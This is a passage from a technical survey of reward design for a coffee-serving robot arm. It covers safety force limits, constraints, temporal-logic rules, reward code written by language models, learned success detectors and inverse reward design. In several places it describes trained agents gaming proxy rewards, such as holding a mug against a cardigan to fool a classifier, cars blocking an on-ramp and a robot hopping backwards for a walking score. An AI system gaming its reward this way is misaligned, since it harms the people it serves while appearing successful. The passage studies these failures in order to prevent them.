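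Booth and colleagues compared reward functions in a small grid world where an agent has to find water before it can eat. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Each reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the agents' results on the true measure. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. In a comparison of four learning algorithms using 107 functions, the correlations between the rankings for each pair of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

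Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, also had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The correct policy scored highest under 83% of the final rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. This is the same kind of failure as at the desk and the dining table.

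Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layout. Of these, 15 had abandoned an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. For two of the four algorithms, the sparse reward was the best one tested.

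The interviews suggest that these rewards went wrong because most participants rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, without considering how the points would add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. The study covers a single toy task with a one-hour limit, so the percentages may not carry over to professional robot teams. Still, a kitchen has many more layouts than this grid, which makes it much harder to calculate the best policy and notice the mistake.

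A newer aid, the metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. It can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't match their actual ones.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

Some requirements for robots near people have agreed numerical limits. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists maximum contact forces for each part of the body. ISO adopted the same values in ISO/TS 15066, its technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

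| Body part | Clamped against something | Free to move away |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Face | 65 N | No value; the design should prevent contact |

Force and pressure have separate limits, because a sharp edge hurts at a lower force than a flat surface does. A robot system fails if it exceeds either limit.

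ISO (2025) moved most of the technical specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the current standard. The contact limits are now in an annex as non-binding guidance. According to the gripper manufacturer Robotiq, the limit for clamped hands and fingers is still 140 N. The companion standard for the robot itself, ISO 10218-1, now has a class for light, slow arms. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that an arm in this class has moving parts of at most 10 kg and cannot exceed a speed of 250 mm/s or a force of 50 N.

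These standards cover industrial workplaces, and ISO 10218-2 explicitly excludes household products. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots (ISO, 2014). By mid-2026, a revised edition of ISO 13482 was in its final approval stage. The industrial limits are still a useful starting point for the coffee arm, but they are designed for working adults, and a home may also contain children.

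An engineer can put such limits in the reward as penalties or impose them as constraints:

maximize J(π), subject to force ≤ 140 N and speed ≤ 250 mm/s at every step

A penalty allows a robot to exceed the limit if it gains enough points elsewhere. Suppose each newton above 140 N subtracts 0.01 points and the arm can shorten its path by 2 m by briefly squeezing somebody's hand against the table with 500 N. The squeeze loses 3.6 points and the shorter path gains 4, so training favours the squeeze. The simulated itch-scratching robot scored well while reaching nearly twenty times the limit for a clamped arm. A constraint does not allow this trade-off, so the engineer does not have to retune it when the furniture moves.

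A penalty changes the policy only after the arm has broken the limit during training, whereas a limit in the motor controller applies from the first episode. Under DGUV's guidance, engineers measuring contact forces also disregard any limit on force or speed that is not a designated safety function, so they would not count gentleness that a policy has merely learned.

Constraints can leave the arm with no permitted way to finish, so it needs a fallback, such as stopping or setting the mug down. They also depend on the right measurements, and a force sensor in the wrist can't measure the pressure under a sharp edge. A fixed minimum distance would make a handover impossible, so the controller might lower the permitted speed as the arm approaches the person.

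Comfort is much harder to express as a limit. Contact within the limits can still hurt. The pressure limits are the third quartile of pain thresholds measured in 100 people, so about three quarters of them had begun to feel pain at that pressure. There is no comparable table for courtesy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are very few, but it is unsurprising that people disagree more about manners than about results. Comfort therefore fits better as a term in the reward than as a limit, with a weight that can change when the person objects.

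### Rules about the whole episode

A sum of rewards cannot always express "never do this". Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example that is easy to adapt to the mug. Suppose a narrow route always brushes the laptop for one step before the arm reaches the person. A wide route is usually clear, but with probability p the arm gets permanently stuck against the laptop. The person wants the best chance of a delivery without any contact, so the wide route is better whenever p is below 1.

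Let γ be 0.8, a delivery earn 1 point, and each step in contact cost r points. The narrow route scores 0.8 − r. The wide route scores 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because a cost of r at every step from then on adds up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. The wide route therefore wins only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

Any penalty above 0.16 works at p = 0.1, but no penalty works at p = 0.3, because the left side is negative for every positive r. The sum measures how long contact lasts, but the person cares whether it happens at all.

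Linear temporal logic can state this directly. It combines ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so the rule becomes "no contact until delivery", and the robot maximizes the probability of satisfying it. A program that applies the rule needs one extra bit of memory to record whether contact has happened. The tilt condition in S needs the same kind of memory, so an engineer can get this benefit without the logic. The logic adds a systematic way to write such rules and convert them into an objective a learning algorithm can maximize.

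In standard temporal logic, an action that keeps the arm in a good state forever satisfies the rule "always stay in a good state" with probability 1. If the action has even a tiny probability of leaving that state at each step, it will eventually break the rule, so the probability drops to 0. No fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish these two cases. Littman and colleagues therefore let each operator expire with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 0.1, an action that leaves the good state with probability 0.001 per step scores about 0.99, so a small error in estimating the chance of leaving causes only a small error in the score.

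The rule still treats a light touch and a laptop knocked to the floor as the same failure. Once the arm has touched the laptop, it cannot restore the score, so the rule does not reward it for limiting the damage. The engineer must also choose the expiry probability, and the robot must detect "contact" and "delivery" from its sensor readings.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write the formulas. Two early systems, Eureka and Text2Reward (both 2024), established the basic method, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes. A language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes candidate reward functions in Python. Another program trains a policy with each candidate and evaluates it, and the language model uses the results to revise the code. Text2Reward could also use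 comments from people as feedback. In one round of Eureka on a simulated button-pressing task, the best of eight candidates produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

Later systems check candidates differently. CARD (2025) tests whether a candidate gives recorded successes higher scores than recorded failures before training begins. RDA (2026) has a vision-language model rate images of the trained policy, so it doesn't need a benchmark's own score. The benchmark study tested 30 such design choices, but only four clearly helped. Two simple recipes that combined a few of these choices with RDA ranked first and second overall.

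These systems automate trial and error, but they can still make the mistakes that come with it. In the benchmark's humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot earned a similar walking score by hopping backwards. Automatic judges can also lack the evidence they need. RDA was less consistent on assistive tasks, and the study suggests that images may not show whether a robot has properly bathed a patient. At one point, a model was scoring video clips whose camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed and rendered the clips again.

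Reward code written by a language model needs the same measurements as code written by hand, so Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of reward most practical in simulation or in rooms full of instruments. A language model could write the mug's formula in seconds, including the penalty for time near the laptop, but on a real robot arm someone would still have to supply a program that finds the laptop in the camera image.

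## Learning to detect success from examples

An engineer can record good and bad handovers and train a neural network to tell them apart, instead of writing a program that finds the laptop, the mug and the person's hand in a camera image. The trained network is a success detector, a learned model (or sometimes a program) that uses sensor readings to classify an episode as a success or a failure. Its output serves as the reward. The engineer doesn't have to choose features and weights, but does have to find examples that cover whatever the robot might do.

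### Detectors for one task

Early detectors covered one task, and people supplied labels while the robot trained. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel and colleagues used an expert's ratings of a robot arm's attempts to teach it to grasp. Their algorithm predicted each rating from measurements of the outcome, which an engineer had to choose, and estimated the prediction's uncertainty. It requested a rating from the expert only when one would be informative. Many attempts therefore needed no human judgment.

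Later detectors learned directly from camera images. For example, an engineer might take 80 pictures of a person holding the mug and 80 of the mug somewhere else, then train a classifier to output the probability that a picture shows a success. The classifier may do very well on new pictures of these two kinds, but a policy trained with its output as the reward will soon produce other kinds of pictures.

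Many different rules separate those 160 pictures equally well. If the person wore a cardigan that day, the network might have learned to respond to a mug next to knitted wool. The training data doesn't determine the network's output for pictures unlike the 160, so some of those pictures get high scores by accident. Random motion would seldom produce such pictures, but reinforcement learning makes any action that raised the score more common. If holding the mug against a cardigan on the back of a chair scores 0.97 and a real handover scores 0.95, training pushes the robot towards holding the mug against the cardigan instead of handing it to the person.

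A method called VICE, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, counters this by retraining the classifier while the policy learns. The user supplies only pictures of success. The algorithm labels everything in the policy's recent attempts as failure, updates the classifier, trains the policy a little further and repeats. In a simplified version that uses equal numbers of both kinds of picture, the ideal output for a picture x is

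D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) is how common x is among the success pictures and q(x) is how common it is in the policy's attempts. The chair never appears among the success pictures, so p(x) = 0 and its score falls to 0 once the policy starts using it.

Some of the policy's successful attempts now have the wrong label. If 20% of attempts succeed and look just like the user's pictures, the successes score 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. If every attempt succeeds, they score 0.5. The wrong labels lower the reward for success, but it stays above the reward for the chair.

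The method fails on kinds of success missing from the user's pictures. If everyone in the pictures takes the mug with the right hand, the classifier learns to reject someone taking it with the left. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh and colleagues addressed such gaps by having the robot occasionally show the user a picture that the classifier had scored highly and ask whether it was a success. A "no" corrects a false success, and a "yes" adds a kind of success that the original pictures lacked. A real arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster with 25 questions. Harder tasks, such as draping a cloth over a box, took fewer than 75. But a new task, or perhaps even a new kitchen, requires new pictures and questions.

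### RoboReward and made-up failures

A general reward model scores a video against an instruction. Training one requires videos of failed attempts at many tasks, which are scarce. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot episodes, consists mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes could match every training label by giving every video the top score.

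Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures in two ways for their model, RoboReward. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models proposed these instructions, and a vision-language model discarded those that did not fit. Second, they kept the instruction but cut the video short, so that it ended with the task unfinished. The team also used real failures from RoboArena, a set of policy trials, all on one type of robot, that people had scored.

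RoboReward gives each episode a score from 1 to 5. The coffee examples below are illustrations.

| Score | Meaning | A coffee episode that might earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task | The arm moves but never touches the mug |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | The arm lifts the mug and stops |
| 3 | Good progress, but major requirements unmet | The mug reaches the person, but the arm doesn't let go |
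| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | The person has the mug, with a few drops on the outside |
| 5 | Every requirement met | The person has the mug and nothing has spilled |

The team chose a five-point score after comparing three reward models on three simulated tasks. One model output success or failure, another output continuous progress, and the third output progress in five steps. Policies trained on either kind of progress learned almost as fast as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure model worked much less well. One likely reason is that a wrong success-or-failure answer reverses the whole reward, whereas a wrong progress score is often off by just one step. The team preferred five steps to a continuous scale because people can label them more consistently.

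On a benchmark of 2,831 episodes with human-checked labels, the larger version of RoboReward, with 8 billion parameters, had a mean error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5, and 0.906 for Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Models with the same mean error can still differ in the ways that matter most for training. A mean error of about 0.67 could come from being one point off in two episodes out of three, or from giving full marks to a complete failure in one episode out of six, which would be far worse for a robot that learns from the scores. Mean error also varied a lot between robots and scenes, reaching 1.394 for RoboReward on one two-armed robot.

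Removing the made-up failures from training raised the smaller version's mean error on the benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena's trials, they made almost no difference, with errors of 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. The rest of the benchmark contains made-up failures of the same two kinds, so part of the overall gain may come from training on the same kinds of example as the test. Neither method of making up failures produces, for example, a video of a mug slipping from the gripper and hitting the floor.

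Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a real arm, starting from a policy that rarely succeeded. The arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel in one task and open a drawer in the other.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

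Each figure comes from 20 trials. The difference between a person's reward and RoboReward is five trials on the first task and two on the second, which could be chance. RoboReward's lead over the Gemini model on the first task is eight trials, which is less likely to be chance. In separate simulated experiments, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the policy trained on it, which is consistent with the real-robot ranking.

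### Robometer and comparisons between videos

A failed episode is hard to score moment by moment. If the arm brings the mug most of the way, drifts back and then drops it, people may disagree about whether its best progress was 60% or 80%, but they would still agree that a clean handover was better. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to train on failures that nobody had scored.

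Their model, Robometer, starts from an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. During training it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each, and the algorithm minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss, L_pref, is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct ranking of the two videos. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

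The progress loss, L_prog, applies to individual frames. In a successful demonstration, frame t out of T has a target of t/T, so the fourth of eight frames should score 0.5. The model predicts a distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the loss measures how far that distribution is from the target. The t/T target assumes that demonstrations advance at a steady rate. If the arm waits half the episode for the person to look up from the laptop, the wait counts as half the progress.

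The success loss, L_succ, trains a yes-or-no output for each frame, with "yes" as the target only at the end of a successful demonstration. This output can signal when to stop an episode.

A program builds the comparisons from existing recordings. It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task. It also plays part of a demonstration backwards, so that a mug that had reached the person's hand appears to move away, and lowers the progress targets to match. All these comparisons show only which video completes the task better, so they provide no evidence about which of two good handovers a particular person would prefer.

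The training data includes over a million episodes from 21 types of robot, together with videos of people and simulations. The team tested versions of the method with parts removed, measuring how well the model's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful episodes in unfamiliar settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed episodes raised it to 0.64. A popular measure, the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so it would not have shown the improvement.

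Training with Robometer raised a real arm's success rate on a one-stage task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for the smaller version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward 20%. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to RoboReward giving top scores when the arm picked up the wrong object. The system treated those scores as successes, so it rewarded the mistake and ended the episode. Robometer's success output ended episodes and started the second stage automatically, but a person still had to put the objects back.

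The team also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 recordings, 70 of which were failures. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. Robometer averaged 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

### Other trained models

Robometer gives three kinds of output from one network. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate model for each kind. One compares an earlier image with the current one, another estimates progress in steps of 10%, and a third decides whether the task is complete. The labels for all three models come from the timing of frames in demonstrations.

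In simulation, a starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Further training raised this to 58.9% with the progress model, 57.0% with the completion model and 56.6% with the comparison model. Adding the three rewards gave 55.3%, and the simulator's own reward gave 60.7%. Under the same conditions, Robometer reached 57.4% and RoboReward 53.4%, which is below the starting policy. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so gaps of one or two points mean little. But Robometer's gain here is far smaller than its developers reported, so its value depends on the task and setup.

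On real robots, Wu and colleagues instead used the progress model to score 60 recorded attempts at each of four tasks, then trained the policy to imitate the better ones. All four tasks improved, with success rising from 47% to 62% at opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% at pulling a tissue from a box. Scoring with the same vision-language model without the extra training raised success on the tissue task to 95% but lowered it on the drawer task to 18%.

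*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a newer detector that returns only the probability that the episode succeeded. The detector is a model with 27 billion parameters that receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and, where available, the last image from each extra camera. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on a type of robot in its training data and 78.2% on videos from laboratories and robots that were not in that data. Before the robot training, the model scored 79.4% on those unfamiliar videos.

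The probabilities were also less reliable in unfamiliar settings. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 on the unfamiliar ones, where RoboJev's predictions were often too low. A threshold that works in the laboratory may therefore reject good handovers in a kitchen, so Chen suggests using labelled episodes from the new setting to choose the threshold. Nobody had yet trained a policy on RoboJev's scores.

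### Frontier models without robot training

By late 2026, the largest general-purpose models, without any robot training, could match or beat specialised reward models, though results depended on the prompt. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that rewarded pixel changes between frames, so any motion would have scored well.

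Their method, whose name is short for "describe and assess", separates describing what the robot did from judging whether it succeeded. First, the model uses the instruction and the video to list objects, including some that don't matter to the task so that the list doesn't reveal it. A second call describes what the robot did, using the video and the list but not the instruction, so it can't simply report that the robot did as instructed. A third call gets the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that.

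In a ranking test with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two-part method beat a plain prompt only when it included the list of objects. The plain prompt scored 0.49 on the same scale as before. The two-part method scored 0.46 without the list, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered, and 0.63 with it. Larger models scored higher, with 0.71 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 for Gemini 4 Argon. Robometer's developers reported 0.64 on the same videos.

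The method also worked as a reward. A robot that was supposed to put fruit in a bowl kept grasping an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training on rewards that Gemini 3 Flash produced with this method, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which uses the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether the video matches the instruction, the robot's success rate ended at 5%.

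Liang, Lin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. They checked how well each evaluator ranked finished episodes and whether it detected setbacks, moments when the robot lost progress. Some of their single-camera results follow.

| Evaluator | Ranking of finished episodes (1 is perfect) | Setbacks it detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
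|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (smaller version) | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |

The two general-purpose models did best at ranking, and Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on robot data, was the best of the specialised models. All five were poor at detecting setbacks. The result also depends on how the model is queried. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time instead of seeing the whole video, it detected 36% of setbacks, but only 33% of the setbacks it reported were real.

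These differences affect which uses each evaluator suits. An evaluator can choose the best of ten recorded handovers if it ranks them correctly, but a reward given at every step must also fall when the mug slips, and none of the evaluators did this reliably. Many were especially weak when the robot put an object in the wrong place, because the grasp, movement and release all look like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. Several models, including TOPReward, scored at least half of the failed episodes with a wrong object, a wrong destination or no real effect as high as a typical success.

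None of the 27 models could indicate that the camera hadn't shown the outcome. Most of the models that compared two moments at a time still indicated progress on videos with no view of the task. This problem is likely to arise in homes, because people often can't tell from a video whether a task succeeded either. Chen reports that when one person labelled 200 videos shared online by robot hobbyists and researchers, 65 were too unclear to judge. Extra cameras helped models that accept each view as a separate input.

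### Rewards that go to failures

A detector's accuracy on a test set with similar numbers of successes and failures can be misleading early in training, when most episodes fail. Suppose a detector passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures, roughly RoboJev's accuracy on the familiar robot, and the policy succeeds 5% of the time. On average, 1,000 episodes include 50 successes and 950 failures, and the detector passes 47.5 of each, so half of the rewards go to failures.

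If p is the policy's success rate, the share of rewards that go to real successes is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

The last column below repeats the calculation for a detector that passes 78% of successes and 22% of failures. Given its accuracy on unfamiliar robots, RoboJev would have roughly these rates if it made both kinds of error equally often.

| Policy's success rate | Rewards to real successes, 95% and 5% | Rewards to real successes, 78% and 22% |
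|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% | 28% |
| 50% | 95% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% |

The robot can still learn from such a reward if the errors are random, because a success earns 0.95 on average and a failure 0.05, although the noise slows training. Imitating every episode that passes works less well, because half of those episodes are failures.

Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous. Suppose the 47.5 failures that pass are all the same behaviour, such as setting the mug down beside the person's hand, and the detector passes it every time. That behaviour earns a reward of 1 and a real handover earns 0.95 on average, so training favours setting the mug down. As the policy does this more often, the detector's error rate on failures rises from 5% towards 100%. Wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object that was not named, can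 become more common in this way even while the policy's success rate improves.

Making the detector strict enough is difficult. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the detector can pass only 0.26% of failures for 95% of rewards to go to real successes. To confirm such a low rate with 95% confidence, an engineer would need to test the detector on about 1,140 failures and have none pass. It is often easier to have a person check the episodes that pass, which in the example means 95 out of 1,000. These checks become less necessary as the policy improves.

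Checking for success repeatedly makes a false positive more likely during an episode. If a detector runs 30 times during an episode, ends it at the first positive result, and has an independent 5% chance of a false positive each time, 79% of failed episodes will end with a reward. The actual figure would be lower because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. Requiring several positive results in a row also lowers it.

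### Cost, labels, delay and memory

| Detector | Labels for a new task | Evidence for each score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One answer per episode | Whatever the person saw |
| Classifier with questions (2019) | Success pictures and up to about 75 answers | One image |
| RoboReward | None | Video of the whole episode |
| Robometer | None | Eight frames, from the start up to now |
| Progress model of Wu and colleagues | None | The current image, sometimes with the first |
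| RoboJev | None, or a few to set the threshold | Ten frames and final images from extra cameras |
| Describe-and-assess prompting | None | A few frames from the whole episode, often eight |

Having a person judge success is often easiest for a single task. Each of RoboReward's real-robot runs lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so each run had at least 86 episodes. Someone already in the room to put the toy monkey back can also press a button to record whether the episode succeeded. Automatic scoring is more useful across many tasks, or for recordings that already exist. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per episode on a single data-centre processor, and Chen puts the computing cost at about $0.19 per 1,000 episodes, excluding video handling. At that rate, scoring a catalogue of 68,555 episodes would cost about $13.

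Delay matters more when the robot needs a score during the episode. The progress model of Wu and colleagues takes about 0.36 seconds per answer, and their comparison model takes about 7 seconds because it writes out its reasoning first. Scoring each of 6,000 steps would take 36 minutes with the first and nearly 12 hours with the second. Wu and colleagues therefore scored every tenth step and reused that score in between. Scoring twice as often did not consistently help. Prompted frontier models are also slow, and each request costs money, so they suit scoring after the episode better than during it. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model for frequent updates and a large one only at important or uncertain moments.

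A fast model that uses only the current image has no memory of earlier steps. If the arm has to bring coffee to two people, the two handovers may look almost the same, and the score can't show which one is happening. RoboJev's rankings on unfamiliar robots were clearly worse when it had only the final image. But a handful of frames can also miss brief events. In a 30-second episode, ten evenly spaced frames are 3.3 seconds apart, so a half-second tilt has only about a 15% chance of appearing in one of them. The joint encoders record that tilt every time. An engineer can therefore use hand-written rules for tilt and force, and use the video model to judge whether the person took the mug.

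## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was meant

The arm has one proxy reward, which the engineer has tested in only a few settings, whether the engineer wrote rules, trained a detector or combined the two. A home will contain things that those settings lacked. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the proxy as evidence about the intended reward only in the settings where the engineer tested it.

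### Working backwards from the proxy

The method inverts the reward design problem, which has four parts: an intended reward, a training environment, a set of proxy rewards that the designer could write, and a model of how the robot behaves under each one. The designer wants the proxy that leads the robot to earn the most intended reward in the training environment. To find it, they need to recognise good behaviour when they see it, but they don't need to know the intended weights as numbers.

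The inverse problem starts from the proxy and the training environment and works out which intended rewards could have led a reasonably competent designer to write that proxy. The central assumption is that the better a proxy's behaviour in training, judged by the intended reward, the more likely the designer is to write it:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β w*·μ(w̃) )

Here w̃ and w* are the proxy's weights and the intended weights, and μ(w̃) is the feature expectations of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment, so w*·μ(w̃) is the intended reward that the robot gets by following the proxy. The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, and at very high β they almost always pick the best one.

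Suppose an engineer can write one of two proxy rewards for the coffee task. One makes the arm take a wide path around the person, and the other makes it take a quick path close to their face. The intended reward is one of two candidates, which score the paths as follows.

| Intended reward | Wide path | Quick path |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort matters more | 8 | 4 |
| Speed matters more | 5 | 7 |

The engineer writes the proxy for the wide path. With β = 1, an engineer who cared more about comfort would write it with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁴), or 98%, and one who cared more about speed would write it with probability 12%. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that comfort matters more is now 89%. With β = 0.1 it is only 57%, because a careless engineer's choice is weak evidence.

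In general, the posterior, which is the reward estimate after seeing the proxy, is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp( β w·μ(w̃) ) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior, the probability of each candidate before seeing the proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up exp(β w·μ(v)) over every proxy v that the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that paid 10 extra points for every possible behaviour would look about 22,000 times more likely at β = 1, even though those points give no reason to prefer one proxy to another.

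Z(w) has two terms when there are two proxies, but infinitely many when the weights are continuous, and each term requires working out how the robot would behave under a different proxy. If that takes an hour of training, a sample of 1,000 proxies takes about six weeks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first sums over a sample of proxies. The second sums over possible motions, which amounts to inferring a reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour.

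### When the designer model is wrong

The assumption suits a reward that an engineer has kept revising until the behaviour looks right, but not a first draft. Most practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues revised their rewards this way, but the researchers' hunger-and-thirst task showed that even a revised reward can favour the wrong behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that their four test problems violate the assumption behind inverse reward design. In one, the written reward uses average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow, and the trained cars block a motorway on-ramp so that no other cars can merge. Under inverse reward design, this behaviour would count as evidence of what the designer wanted. They instead keep the written reward and learn a correction to it from comparisons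 between episodes. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on all four problems, though a program simulated the human judgments.

Designers also can't correct what they don't notice. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on care tasks, where success can depend on contact force. An engineer who checks the coffee arm on video may approve a handover that squeezes the person's fingers, and the squeeze will then be treated as acceptable in the inference.

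The robot's calculation must also account for how the engineer turned rewards into behaviour. *RDA* (2026) includes the learning algorithm in its definition of reward design because the same reward can produce different policies under different algorithms. A proxy tuned with one algorithm is therefore misleading evidence if the robot's calculation assumes another.

### A laptop on the new table

Suppose the engineer gives 10 points for a handover, subtracts points for long paths, and tests the reward only on tables without a laptop. The written reward has no laptop term. The intended weight for carrying the mug over a laptop could be 0 or −20, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 50%.

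No path on the test tables crosses a laptop, so each path gets the same score under both candidates. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and the probabilities stay at 50%. The robot then comes to a table where the short path crosses a laptop and a detour lowers the score by 3 points.

| Route | Proxy taken literally | Intended weight 0 | Intended weight −20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
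| Short path | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Detour | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally chooses the short path, which scores 10 points. A robot that uses the reward estimate values the short path at 10 − 10 = 0 and the detour at 10 − 3 = 7, so it takes the detour.

The 50% that produced this result came entirely from the prior. If the probability of the −20 weight is p, the short path is worth 10 − 20p on average, which is more than 7 whenever p is below 15%. An engineer who started with 10% would get a robot that carries coffee over the laptop. A prior that treats good and bad surprises alike does no better. If weights of −20, 0 and +20 are equally likely, their average is 0 and the robot acts as if it took the proxy literally. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that such priors are hard for people to supply and that learning them is unreliable.

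The prior must also include something close to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of the ground's red, green and blue values. There may be no set of weights that expresses what the designer wants for each kind of ground, in which case inference cannot find one.

The calculation depends just as much on an accurate record of the test tables. Suppose the robot's record wrongly includes the table with the laptop, where the proxy leads to the short path, so that it looks as if the engineer saw the mug cross the laptop and approved. With β = 1 and the detour as the only alternative, the probability of the −20 weight falls below one in 20 million. With β = 0.1 it falls only to 21%, and the robot still takes the detour. A low β therefore gives some protection against inaccurate records, but the robot also learns less from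 accurate ones.

A designer who misunderstands the robot or its surroundings creates a further difficulty. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a case where some switches do the reverse of what the designer believes. In that case, no reward function makes the robot's best policy meet the designer's expectations, so it makes little sense to search for the one true reward behind the proxy.

### Planning for the worst case

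Averaging gives the same result as planning with a single set of weights, the mean of the posterior, so it ignores how uncertain those weights are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and picks the path ξ whose lowest score is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the path. In the laptop example, the short path has a worst case of −10 and the detour has a worst case of 7, so the robot takes the detour even if it gives the −20 weight a probability of only 1%. But that weight has to appear in the sample, and at 1% probability it is missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time.

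The robot can also take the minimum separately at each step, which is more pessimistic. If one candidate subtracts 20 points for crossing a laptop and another subtracts 20 for crossing a phone, a path over both loses 20 points under the whole-path rule and 40 under the step-by-step rule. In the researchers' preliminary tests, the step-by-step rule was much more robust. They suspect this is because the bad weights for different kinds of ground can then come from different candidates in the sample, so no single candidate has to have bad weights for every kind.

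Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the candidate with the −20 weight adds 30 points to every behaviour's score. The short path then scores 10 or 20, depending on the candidate, and the detour 7 or 37. The worst cases are 10 and 7, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. The 30 points are meaningless because they don't change which path scores higher under either candidate. Subtracting each candidate's score for staying put removes them and restores the worst cases of −10 and 7.

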